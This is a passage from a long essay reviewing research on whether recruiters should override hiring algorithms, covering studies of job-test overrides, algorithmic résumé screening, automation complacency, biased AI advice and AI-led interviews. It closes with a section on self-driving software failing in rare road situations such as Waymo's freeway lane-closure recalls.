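Here a is the applicant's value to the company, b is anything else that draws the manager to the applicant, and k, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the manager gives b. This b can reflect a taste for certain kinds of people or an honest mistake, such as trusting an interview impression that has nothing to do with the job. The manager cannot see a exactly, but gets a private signal of it from the interview and the résumé.

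If k is zero, the manager overrides the colour only when the private signal is strong enough to outweigh it. Managers with better signals then make more exceptions and hire better people. The warehouse recruiter who knows which depots closed would override more scores than a newcomer to the district, and the people that recruiter hired would stay longer. A higher k also produces more exceptions, but these make the hires worse. So if managers who make more exceptions tend to hire people who leave sooner, private information cannot be the whole explanation.

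Managers who overruled the score more often tended to hire people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 7 per cent less time in the job, or 6 per cent less after adjusting for the size of the applicant pool, its mix of score colours, the local job market and trends at each site. By this estimate, a company with managers at the 10th percentile of the exception rate would keep its employees about 15 per cent longer than one with managers at the 90th.

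The sites that made more exceptions gained less from the test. At a site with an average exception rate, testing raised tenure by about 26 per cent (0.23 on a logarithmic scale). The gain was 0.14 smaller on that scale for each additional standard deviation in the exception rate, so at a site one standard deviation above the average it was only about 9 per cent.

### Could the managers have been right after all?

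The data show hires but not job offers, which is their biggest gap. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow, the records look the same as if the manager had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as jobs filled, which account for 84 per cent of hires, and the negative link remained. They also compared managers at the same site, who recruit in the same labour market. The data still cannot rule out that some managers lose good applicants month after month because they are slow to make offers, and so only appear to distrust the test.

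Another possibility is that some managers happened to face weak greens and were right to prefer a yellow. To check, the economists looked at greens whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later one. If the managers had judged well, the yellows they chose first should have stayed longer than these greens. Instead, the passed-over greens stayed about 4 per cent longer, though this estimate is imprecise. The result was clearer when a manager had chosen a red first. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red, and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer.

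This is the closest the study comes to judging individual overrides, but it has a selective-labels problem because nobody knows how long the passed-over green applicants who were never hired would have stayed. Those hired later were chosen from the remaining applicants, so they may have been better than the typical green the manager passed over.

Managers who made more exceptions did not get faster workers in exchange for shorter tenure. Six of the companies recorded output per hour, such as calls handled or tests marked, for 62,427 employees. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who produced 0.11 fewer units an hour, against an average of 8.4. The difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a sizeable gain in output.

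These findings come from comparing managers who override the test often with managers who override it less, not from an experiment that gave only some managers the final say. They therefore cannot show that the best number of exceptions is zero. A manager who makes exceptions only in a few strong cases could be improving on the test. Hoffman and colleagues mention a cap on exceptions as a possible compromise. In Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview about this work, Hoffman stresses that the pattern did not hold for every manager and that the value of overrides depends on how a company designs and monitors its hiring.

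### When the software overruled the screeners

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment in hiring for a much more skilled job, software engineering, at a large company. Human screeners normally read each résumé and chose whom to interview. The company trained an algorithm on four years of past applications to predict who would get a job offer, using each applicant's education, work history, listed skills and the other words on the résumé.

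The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged roughly 800 people whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10 per cent. A random draw gave half of them a guaranteed interview. The other half went through the usual human screening, as did everyone the algorithm had not flagged. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment, and the records made it look as if a person had picked everyone interviewed.

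About half of the flagged applicants would have had an interview anyway. The guarantee added another 30 in every 100, and the remaining 20 had withdrawn, mostly to take other jobs. Those extra 30 are the people whom the algorithm wanted and the screeners would have rejected, usually for a lack of qualifications. Cowgill could not pick them out one by one but could calculate how they did as a group:

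pass rate = (offers with guarantee − offers without) / (interviews with guarantee − interviews without)

The pass rate was 37 per cent, which meant about 11 additional offers for every 100 flagged applicants. These people were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews than applicants whom the algorithm and the screeners both liked, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer. On the job, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added or deleted each day. Lines of code are a crude measure, but colleagues reviewed all new code and the company did not reward volume, so employees had little reason to pad it.

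The algorithm did especially well with applicants who lacked a referral, had never worked in the field or had a degree from a less prestigious college. Interviewers rated its picks higher than the screeners' picks on leadership and cultural fit, but not on general aptitude. The screeners had to infer these soft qualities from a résumé, just as the algorithm did, although people are supposed to judge them better than software.

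Cowgill also tested whether the screeners could improve on the algorithm's predictions. Screeners who knew that the algorithm had recommended an applicant agreed with it 85 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for screeners who did not know. They then rated the applicant from 1 to 5. This rating alone predicted to some extent who would pass the interviews, but it added no predictive power once the algorithm's ranking was taken into account. Cowgill found no group of applicants for whom human judgement worked better.

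This test is somewhat unfair to the screeners. They rated only applicants the algorithm had already approved, and they knew its choices, so their ratings were not independent and the weakest applicants were missing. The 2020 version of the paper is also an unfinished draft, with some comparison figures left blank. But the result is unsurprising, because a person and a program reading the same document tend to misjudge the same people.

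### A résumé is not an interview

The screeners in Cowgill's experiment could look up an unfamiliar college or ask a friend about it, which the algorithm could not do, but otherwise they had only the résumé. Their poor results mean they weighed résumés badly, and Cowgill reports that a simple equation with a few variables could recover 70 to 90 per cent of the algorithm's advantage. The results are almost no evidence about how well someone would judge an applicant if they knew something the résumé left out, such as why four depots closed.

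In Cowgill's experiment, the algorithm could get an applicant an interview, but the employees who conducted it still decided whether to make an offer. A company could accept all of Cowgill's results, let software choose whom to interview, and still let people decide whom to hire.

Hoffman's managers had a better chance to use local knowledge, because they could interview applicants and the test's designers had no record of what was said. They still did worse the more they overrode the score, which counts against the usual case for human discretion in a way that Cowgill's result does not. But the data cover only what managers decided, not what they knew, so they don't separate a manager who overrode a score because of a fact about a former employer from one who liked a firm handshake. Overrides were bad on average, which fits the older finding that experts with a formula see too many cases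 as exceptions to it.

There is another use for human decisions that neither employer was paying for. Cowgill's algorithm could learn that unconventional applicants often succeed only because earlier screeners had been inconsistent and sometimes let one through. Cowgill models a screener who chooses the better of two applicants only if

r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances that the better and the weaker applicant will pass, r is the screener's reward for a pass, b is a bias towards the weaker one and η is random variation, such as mood. If η never outweighed b, no applicant of the better type would ever reach an interview, and software trained on the results would copy the bias. If a company now follows the software every time, that source of accidental evidence dries up. Deliberately interviewing a few low-scoring applicants at random would replace it more efficiently than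 waiting for recruiters to have odd days.

### Recruiters try less hard when the software is good

A recruiter who could improve on the software's score still has to make the effort to do so. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better software weakens the incentive to make that effort, so the recruiter and the software together can do worse after the software improves.

In Dell'Acqua's model an applicant is either good or bad, and the software gives a signal s between 0 and 1. For a good applicant the signal has density a·s^(a−1), and for a bad one a·(1 − s)^(a−1). The number a is the software's precision: at 1 the signal is pure noise, and as a grows the signal becomes nearly certain to be right. If good applicants make up a share p of the total, the chance that a given one is good is

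P = s^(a−1)·p / [s^(a−1)·p + (1 − s)^(a−1)·(1 − p)]

The recruiter can accept the software's answer at no cost or investigate at a cost C, which in the model always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter is confident enough to accept the software's answer.

In this example, p is one half, C is 0.2 and the signal is 0.7. With a precision of 2, the applicant has a 70 per cent chance of being good, so the recruiter investigates and gets the answer right. With a precision of 3, the same signal means an 84 per cent chance, so the recruiter does not investigate and is wrong about 16 per cent of such applicants. The same values of p and C give these results over all signals.

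| Precision (a) | Software alone is right | Recruiter and software together are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 98.6% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 97% | 98.8% |

Accuracy falls and then recovers as the software improves. The joint results are so high because Dell'Acqua assumes, for simplicity, that recruiters who investigate are always right. In reality they can still be wrong, so overruling good software can make the results worse.

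Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom assessed 44 job applications. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that had measured each person's mathematical ability, and the recruiters had to pick people on that ability alone. Every decision, including a rejection, therefore had a known right answer. Some recruiters worked without software. Others had software recommendations that were right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or always, and they knew how accurate theirs were. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the remaining 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

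Recruiters with any of the three kinds of software did better on average than those without it, but those whose software was 75 per cent accurate did better than those whose software was 85 per cent accurate. The 75 per cent group spent longer on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the recommendation less often. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences. Their independence helped when the software was weaker but hurt when it was perfect, since every departure from a perfect recommendation is a mistake.

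The evidence for the surprising part is modest. The gap between the 75 and 85 per cent groups was statistically clear on a 10-point scale that took account of recruiters' confidence, but not on the simple measure of right and wrong decisions. Recruiters in both groups had software, so the gap does not show that a recruiter with the weaker program beats the stronger program on its own. The recruiters also judged maths skills from a file, without an interview. The experiment does support the conclusion that a company cannot count on its recruiters to keep looking for exceptions once they trust a score. Drivers who supervise a self-driving car have a similar problem and less time to recover from it.

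### Biased advice and the people who follow it

Employers often have a person review hiring scores to catch unfair ones as well as inaccurate ones. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations that used AI in hiring said they did not reject anyone without human review. The university's researchers tested whether a human reviewer would correct a racially biased recommendation.

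In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues wrote five applications for each of 16 jobs. Two were from white men and two from Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified, and the fifth was from a man who was plainly unqualified. The 528 participants, recruited online, had four minutes to choose three of the five applicants to interview. They did this once without advice and three times with recommendations presented as an AI system's, which the researchers had set to be neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided.

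Without advice, participants favoured white and non-white applicants about equally. For the better-paid jobs, the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white applicants was 49 per cent. It rose to 75 per cent when the advice moderately favoured white applicants and to 90 per cent when it recommended only white applicants. It fell to 25 per cent when the advice moderately favoured non-white applicants and to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white applicants. Participants who rated the advice as poor still shifted towards it in some conditions. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference.

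These participants had little reason to resist the advice, however. The four main applicants were equally qualified, so following it never meant choosing a worse one. Participants also had no stake in the job and knew nothing about the applicants beyond what was on the page. Each participant saw moderately biased advice only once, and nobody can detect a moderate bias from a single list of five people. The experiment is better evidence about one-sided advice, because participants could see the pattern on the screen and mostly followed the advice anyway.

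Professional recruiters in Denmark behaved differently. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the suggestions before searching the database, or skip them and search alone. The search pages hid names, photographs and gender.

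Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the proportion of available women who made a list by the proportion of available men who did. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure, and a ratio below 1 means women are under-represented.

| How the list came about | Vacancies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Software's top suggestions, with no human choice | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiter searching without the suggestions | 21,695 | 0.813 |
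| Recruiter who first looked at the suggestions | 37,070 | 0.854 |

The recruiters corrected some of the software's imbalance. On the 37,070 vacancies where they looked at its suggestions, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854. Even among people contacted directly from the suggested list, the ratio was 0.791.

It is less certain that the combination is fairer than recruiters working alone. Recruiters chose when to skip the suggestions, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The software's ratio was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked at the suggestions and 0.699 overall, so it must have been around 0.68 where they did not. That suggests the skipped vacancies were in fields that drew fewer women, which could explain much of the 0.04 difference between the two human results.

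Unlike the Washington participants, the Jobindex recruiters could find other people, and they contacted about 23 per vacancy. Someone who has to pick three names out of five has far fewer ways to correct a skewed list. But Kaya and Bogers could not see who got the jobs or how well they did them. Their closest measure of quality was whether the people contacted responded positively, and lists with a better gender balance did no worse on that.

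Evidence from Italy points the other way on fairness. Barbareschi and Miserocchi studied more than 250,000 applications to Restworld, a platform that fills jobs in hotels and restaurants. Restworld moved in stages from human shortlisting to a mixture of people and AI, and then to AI. The human reviewers were significantly less likely to shortlist migrants than other applicants with similar experience applying for similar jobs. This penalty varied widely between reviewers, which is hard to explain by anything they knew about the applicants. The reviewers also gave more weight than the software to how a CV looked and to signs that the applicant was a native speaker.

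After the AI was introduced, shortlists grew, and both migrants and natives were more likely to reach an interview and get a job. The longer shortlists may explain some of this increase, and a summary of the work gives no figures on how long the new employees stayed. The software also favours applicants with a stable job history, which made the score misleading in the warehouse example. A reviewer who knew which restaurants had closed could correct for that, but the Restworld results do not separate such corrections from the reviewers' other habits.

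### Where an override might still pay

Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private impressions to be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks. Their data come from jobs without teamwork, where an interviewer's sense of how someone works with others was no help. The managers in the study also rarely supervised the people they hired. A head chef who picks a new cook will find out within days whether the choice was a mistake, and has to work with that person. Such a manager gets better feedback, has more reason to be careful, and knows things about the team that no central test measures.

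Some research outside hiring supports this. Hoffman and colleagues cite one line of research in which managers' discretion over performance ratings was valuable in a skilled service business, and another in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals supplied information that CVs and publication counts lacked. In both cases, though, the experts were judging work or detailed plans, while an interviewer has to judge from an hour's conversation.

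Even for software engineers, who did complex work in teams, the algorithm in Cowgill's study chose better than the human screeners. Experience does not reliably help recruiters either. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters did better than novices with mediocre software but worse with good software. The most promising case is a future supervisor who has met the applicant, knows the team and overrides the score only for a reason that someone else could check. No published field study appears to have shown whether such supervisors improve on a good applicant score, and the Restworld researchers' experiments on keeping people involved are still under way. Software has also begun to conduct interviews, so it may gain the information that supervisors now get mainly from meeting applicants.

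## Can software now gather what only an interviewer used to learn?

Some companies now use software that talks with applicants, asks follow-up questions and records the answers. The warehouse applicant with four jobs in three years could explain to it that the depots had closed. If the software collects such soft information as well as a recruiter does, recruiters lose one of their main arguments for having the final say, that only they have heard the applicant talk. They might still be the best judges of what the applicant said, but field experiments have so far tested the gathering of information much more thoroughly than the judging of it.

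### From a conversation to a report

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a voice agent called Anna that interviews job applicants by phone. Anna's speech recognition turns the applicant's words into text, a large language model composes the next question or reply, and a text-to-speech program says it aloud with suitable stress and pace. All three have to work quickly, because long pauses make a conversation awkward.

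Anna follows the same guide as the company's human recruiters, which covers up to 14 topics. The interview starts with practical matters, such as where the applicant lives and whether they can work changing shifts. It then moves on to career goals, experience and education, and ends with details of the job and the applicant's questions. Recruiters are supposed to adapt their follow-up questions to the applicant, for example by asking about moves between jobs, and the software imitates this.

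Anna's part ends with the conversation. The applicant then takes a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviews the transcript, the recording and the test results, rates the interview from 1 to 3, writes a short comment and decides whether to make an offer.

Other systems also do some of the judging. The latest version of *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes one from micro1, an online recruitment platform. The system draws up a list of skills from the job description, talks with the applicant for 30 to 40 minutes and, for technical jobs, sets a short coding task. A language model then rates each skill as "not familiar", "junior", "mid-level" or "senior".

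The recruiter receives a report with these ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, a score from automated proctoring, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters usually don't open the link, so they see only a few numbers from a long conversation and would probably never read an applicant's explanation about closed depots.

### 70,000 applications for customer service jobs

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. Anna interviewed one group, human recruiters interviewed another, and applicants in the third could choose either.

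Recruiters made the hiring decision in every group, judging their own interviews as well as the records of Anna's. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would decide. The table shows the share of all applicants assigned to each kind of interviewer who reached each stage.

| Stage | AI interviewer (40,103 applications) | Human interviewer (13,557 applications) |
|---|---|---|
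| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

In relative terms, the AI group had 12 per cent more offers, 18 per cent more job starts and 17 per cent more people still employed after a month. All of these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a survey, 61 per cent of the company's recruiters had predicted that AI-led interviews would be of lower quality, and 48 per cent had predicted lower retention.

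There is no sign that the recruiters were more lenient when they had not met the applicant. If they had lowered their standards, a smaller share of their offers should have produced lasting employees. But 56 per cent of the offers after AI interviews led to someone who was still employed a month later, compared with 53 per cent after human interviews, a difference that could be due to chance.

By the paper's counts, 82 per cent of the people who started work in each group were still there after a month. The gain in retention at that point therefore came entirely from more people receiving offers and turning up for the job.

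The revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out that only some of the new employees had performance records and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with PSG after the experiment, but the company had no role in the analysis.

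### What Anna's interviews drew out

Anna covered a median of nine of the 14 topics, compared with five for the recruiters. Half of Anna's interviews covered at least 10 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Applicants had more exchanges with Anna than with recruiters, asked fewer questions and gave fewer short signals of attention or agreement. In human-led interviews, applicants who had more exchanges were more likely to get an offer, while those who asked more questions or gave more of these signals were less likely to. Jabarian and Henkel conclude that Anna drew out more of the information that recruiters use.

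Anna gives everyone much the same interview but still responds to what each person says, which Jabarian and Henkel call "controlled variance" in the revised paper. Human recruiters differ in what they ask and how long they persist, so two equally good applicants may leave very different records.

But some of the difference in topics arose simply because recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early, when the applicant did not meet a requirement such as living close enough to the workplace. Anna did this in only about 7 per cent of interviews. Stopping early saves time when the recruiter is right that the applicant cannot take the job. The link between fuller interviews and offers is also partly circular, since recruiters have a reason to keep talking to people they already like. The transcripts make the paper's explanation plausible, but the experiment did not test it by varying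 the number of topics.

Anna also failed in ways that human interviewers don't. Applicants refused to go on talking to an AI in 5 per cent of its interviews, and another 7 per cent had technical failures. The AI group still did better overall with these applicants included.

The experiment fairly directly challenges the idea that an interviewer has to meet an applicant to judge them well. Recruiters who conducted interviews had a first-hand impression of the applicant, in person at walk-in recruitment sites, while those who judged Anna's interviews had only the recording and transcript. If the first-hand impression had been very valuable, applicants interviewed by people should have had better outcomes. However, these jobs consist largely of talking to customers, often by phone, so a phone recording may capture most of what matters, though it would capture less of how a cook moves around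 a crowded kitchen.

At the walk-in sites, where recruiters had to log their ratings, they scored AI-led interviews slightly higher on average than their own (2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.90) but relied on those scores less when making offers. An interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, compared with about 7 points after an AI interview. Recruiters also gave more weight to the English test after an AI interview.

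Nobody knows whether the recruiters were right to change the weight they gave the scores in this way, because the experiment had no group in which a fixed formula combined the same scores. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review the notes from AI-led interviews as from human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

### When applicants choose their interviewer

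In the third group, 78 per cent of applicants chose Anna, perhaps mainly because Anna could interview them immediately. These applicants had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person, with 3.14 compared with 3.37 out of 6 in English and 47.5 compared with 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills.

An employer could therefore treat an applicant's choice of interviewer as information about the applicant. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi explored this with a model based on the experiment's data, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises their work. If employers ignore the choice, applicants choose whichever interviewer is likely to make them look better, and employers hire more people, including more unsuitable ones. If employers use the choice without applicants knowing, they hire more accurately, but weaker applicants lose out. If everyone understands that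 the choice counts, employers and strong applicants gain slightly, but weaker applicants are still worse off than if the employer assigned interviewers at random.

The model's simulations predicted that combining human and AI screening would give the best overall result. This is some support for keeping people involved, but the company did not observe that result in practice. Most applicants who choose Anna have test scores close to the average for those who choose a recruiter, so a recruiter can infer little about any one applicant from the choice. A recruiter who took it as a sign of weakness would usually misjudge the applicant, who would not know why the application had failed.

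### A report that changed the shortlist

Aka and colleagues ran their experiments at micro1, where two of the four authors work. The first experiment tested whether recruiters choose better when they can see an AI interview report. The company advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. It randomly divided those 1,108 between two sets of recruiters. Both sets saw their applicants' résumés and scores based on matching keywords with the job description, and one set also saw the AI interview reports.

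Each recruiter drew up a shortlist. A hiring manager, usually with expertise in the field, then interviewed everyone shortlisted and passed or failed them. The managers didn't see the AI reports or know which recruiters had chosen which applicants. The pass rate was 46 per cent for applicants chosen with the report and 29 per cent for those chosen without it.

The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the data are compatible with a gain of about 1 to 34 points. Only 140 people reached the final interview, and these figures count those who did not turn up as failures. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics raises the estimate to 28.7 points, but the unadjusted figure depends on fewer assumptions.

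Recruiters who had the report chose people whose résumé scores were about 5.5 points lower than those of people chosen without it. But the AI had rated about 48 per cent of the people they chose mid-level or better on every skill, compared with 23 per cent of those chosen without the report. Hoffman and colleagues, by contrast, had found that managers who overrode a job test made worse choices. An obvious difference is that micro1's recruiters had a second set of measurements, while Hoffman's managers relied on their own impressions.

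The second experiment tested the AI interview in ordinary recruitment for a junior software job. The company randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to one of two processes. In the conventional process, recruiters saw only the résumé and its score. In the AI process, the company first asked applicants to do an AI interview, and recruiters also saw the report for anyone who completed it. Hiring managers then assessed 35 finalists from each process without knowing which process each finalist had come from. They passed 19 from the AI process and 12 from the conventional one.

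That is a difference of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11.8, so the result is compatible with no effect or a gain of about 43 points. The cause is also less clear than in the first experiment, because only a quarter of the invited applicants completed the AI interview, and those who did may have been keener on the job. Recruiters for the AI process also had more applicants to choose from, which could account for about 4.5 points of the difference in one of the paper's simulations.

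Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, describe the 2025 version of this research as a comparison between applicants who had an AI interview and applicants who had none. The second experiment has the same design. The first experiment is better evidence about the report itself, because every applicant in it had completed the interview and the recruiters differed only in what they saw. Its 17.5-point gain is therefore the figure to use for the value of the information.

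Much of what the report added was a check on technical skill, which is not soft information in the usual sense. In the second experiment, 21 per cent of people who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé that the AI rated them "not familiar" with. An outside developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with the AI in 96 per cent of 180 judgements about whether an applicant had shown a given skill. A recruiter without a technical background could hardly have made this check in a friendly conversation.

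The report was most useful for people with little on their résumés. Aka and colleagues used records of 4,372 earlier candidates to build models that predicted who would pass the final interview. They measured how often a model ranked a random candidate who passed above a random one who failed, which guessing would achieve 50 per cent of the time. Adding the AI's ratings raised this figure from 62 to 79 per cent for junior jobs, and from 78 to 86 per cent for other jobs.

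All of these results measure success by a hiring manager's opinion. The experiments did not track job performance, so they show only that the report helps recruiters find people whom managers will like. Managers still rejected many of the best-rated people. In the first experiment, only about 54 per cent of finalists whom the AI had rated mid-level or better on every skill passed the final interview. The managers may have noticed weaknesses that the AI missed, or they may have been inconsistent, and selective labels make it impossible to tell which.

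### People and software judging the same answers

Avery and colleagues compared how people and software judge interviews that have already been recorded. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to an asynchronous interview with no live interviewer, in which applicants see a question, have a minute to practise and record an answer of up to two minutes. The five questions asked for examples of qualities such as composure, dependability and building relationships. The answers are much closer to soft information than coding test results are.

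Avery and colleagues analysed 1,019 completed interviews, which both software and professional recruiters had rated. The software used only applicants' words. It transcribed each answer, extracted features from the text with a language model, and converted them into a score from 0 to 5. The recruiters rated the same qualities on the same scale, but they could also hear applicants' voices and, in the video interviews, see their faces.

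About a year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see whether applicants had a new job or role, whether those without work had found a job, and how senior their positions were. The software's scores generally predicted these outcomes at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores or measures taken from CVs. Avery and colleagues suggest that the software detects soft skills and potential that people overlook.

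They also found that the recruiters' ratings, and the accuracy of those ratings, changed with the time of day. Recruiters tended to let the first answer influence their ratings of later ones, and they bunched their scores together, which made it harder to tell strong applicants from average ones. The software's ratings did not vary with the time of day, and the software judged each answer more independently of the others.

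However, the software learned from people what a composed or dependable answer sounds like. Its developers trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three expert assessors, and it then applied the standard it had learned to everyone in the same way. Some of its advantage may therefore come from applying many people's judgement without tiring as a person would. That would still be a good reason to use its scores, but it would not mean that the software detects things no person can.

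The software also gave women higher scores than men on average, while the recruiters tended to do the opposite. Shortlists based on the software's scores would have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points and the share of applicants from racial groups under-represented in the technology industry by over 7 points. A shortlist that looks fairer is not necessarily more accurate, but the software's predictions were better, which makes it harder to argue that the recruiters' lower ratings of these groups reflected insight.

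The outcomes are a rough measure of ability. A LinkedIn profile shows whether some employer wanted a person, not how well that person worked, and an applicant who was already senior is likely to be senior a year later. The recruiters were also outsiders hired by the researchers to rate recordings. They could not ask follow-up questions and knew nothing about the team with the vacancy. The comparison is a good test of how consistently people rate the same answers, but it leaves out the local knowledge that might justify an override.

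Some applicants also drop out rather than do an automated interview. Only 40 per cent of those invited to an asynchronous interview completed it, compared with 68 per cent for a live video interview with a person, though the live figure is less certain because that group had only 94 people. In a control group, where applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85 per cent did. Well-qualified applicants dropped out in large numbers too, and the better the software is at judging answers, the more an employer loses when they do. Women completed asynchronous interviews slightly less often than men.

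### The decision itself remains untested

This evidence supports letting a person decide with information that software has gathered. It is strongest for high-volume jobs with a standard interview, where Jabarian also thinks voice AI currently fits best (*Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Chicago Booth). But none of the three field studies measured what the person's final say added. PSG's recruiters decided in every group, and at micro1, recruiters chose every shortlist and managers made every final decision. Avery and colleagues compared ratings, not hiring decisions.

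In a direct test, AI would interview all the applicants. Recruiters would then decide on a random half of them, and the company would apply a fixed rule based on the interview and test scores to the rest. The company would compare how well the two groups of new employees worked and how long they stayed. If the recruiters' group did better, the difference would be the value their judgement added to the information the software had collected.

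PSG's data suggest that the test would be worthwhile. Some recruiters made offers to a much larger share of applicants than others did, and those who made many offers after human interviews also tended to make many after AI interviews (a correlation of 0.87). Anna had made the conversations more uniform, but the decisions still depended heavily on the recruiter. A fixed rule would probably improve the decisions if recruiters differ because of personal habits, but it would lose useful knowledge if they differ because of what they know about local applicants and vacancies. Jabarian and Henkel mention both kinds of explanation, but their data don't show which is right.

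Some things won't come up in an interview, however well the software conducts it, because the applicant doesn't know them. A manager may know that two members of the team have stopped speaking to each other and that the new hire will have to work with both. A former colleague may tell a manager who trusts them, in private, that an applicant is brilliant but takes credit for other people's work. In the warehouse example, the applicant can tell the software that the depots closed, but the recruiter confirms it from knowing the district.

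A manager who knows what the team needs can often add questions about it before the interviews begin. A colleague's private reference is harder to pass on, since the colleague may be frank only because nobody is keeping a record. But without a record, nobody else can check whether the colleague is right or acting on a grudge, so the reference would be a weak basis for an override under Meehl's broken-leg test.

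None of these experiments tested whether a private reference or knowledge of a team's current needs predicts how well someone will do the job. Aka and colleagues suggest that people who take a larger part in choosing a colleague may have more confidence in the new hire or coordinate better with others involved in the hiring. They leave open whether this affects how employees turn out. If it does, a manager's involvement could be valuable even when the manager knows nothing about the applicant that the software missed.

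## In which road situations does self-driving software fail where a person would cope?

Waymo filed at least five safety recalls for the software in its driverless taxis between December 2025 and November 2026. They covered stopped school buses, flooded roads, junctions where police direct traffic and, in two recalls, closed freeway lanes. An attentive driver would usually cope with all of these. In several incidents the software had detected the bus, the water or the officer and then done the wrong thing, so it did not always lack a fact that the driver would have had. An applicant score does lack such a fact when nobody has recorded why the depots closed.

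### Why rare situations are hard

Engineers call such situations edge cases, a term that used to mean an extreme value or a boundary condition. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, applies it to anything that training did not cover well enough, even if it looks ordinary to people. An elephant on a city street is an edge case, and so are people dressed in yellow if the training data contained too few of them. Koopman also gives the example of a pedestrian standing still while moving at 20 miles an hour, presumably on an electric scooter.

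There are too many such cases to collect one by one. Suppose that there are 100,000 kinds of odd event and that each happens once in a billion miles on average. A car then meets some odd event every 10,000 miles. The chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind is

P(never met) = e^(−N/m)

where N is the number of miles the fleet has driven and m is the average number of miles between events of that kind. After 100 million miles the chance is e^(−0.1), or 90 per cent. A fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would meet about 200 odd events a week, and about 180 of them would be of a kind it had never met before. Doubling its experience to 200 million miles would only reduce the 180 to about 164.

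The figures are invented, and the calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because software can handle a new event that resembles old ones. Engineers also stage or simulate events they can think of. For example, Waymo tested its cars with Austin's own school buses in December 2025. That leaves the events that nobody thought of and that misleadingly resemble something familiar.

Many of these situations involve a familiar object whose context changes what a driver should do. Koopman's main example is the stop sign. At a junction, it means stop, then go when the way is clear. When a road worker holds it, it means wait until the worker turns it round. On a school bus, it means stay stopped until the arm folds away. Software can recognise the sign and still apply the wrong rule. Austin police have also reported Waymo cars that failed to recognise funeral processions, according to GSMinfo's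 *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. Drivers have to recognise the whole line of cars as a procession to know not to cut in, because each car looks like any other.

Software can also be wrong without any sign of doubt. A program that sorts objects into known categories has to divide 100 per cent of its confidence among them, so it may give something unfamiliar a 95 per cent score for the nearest category. Likewise, a program that compares possible manoeuvres will always find one that scores best. A puzzled driver tends to slow down and look again. Software does this only if its designers gave it a reliable way to detect unfamiliar scenes, including ones nobody anticipated. Koopman's plan for handling edge cases with human help begins with this detection, since a car that does not register a problem will not request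 help.

Making the software more cautious does not solve the problem, because stopping can also be the wrong response. Many Waymo cars stopped when they should not have during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes what went wrong the following spring. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered a planned construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones beside a closed lane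 and into the roadworks.

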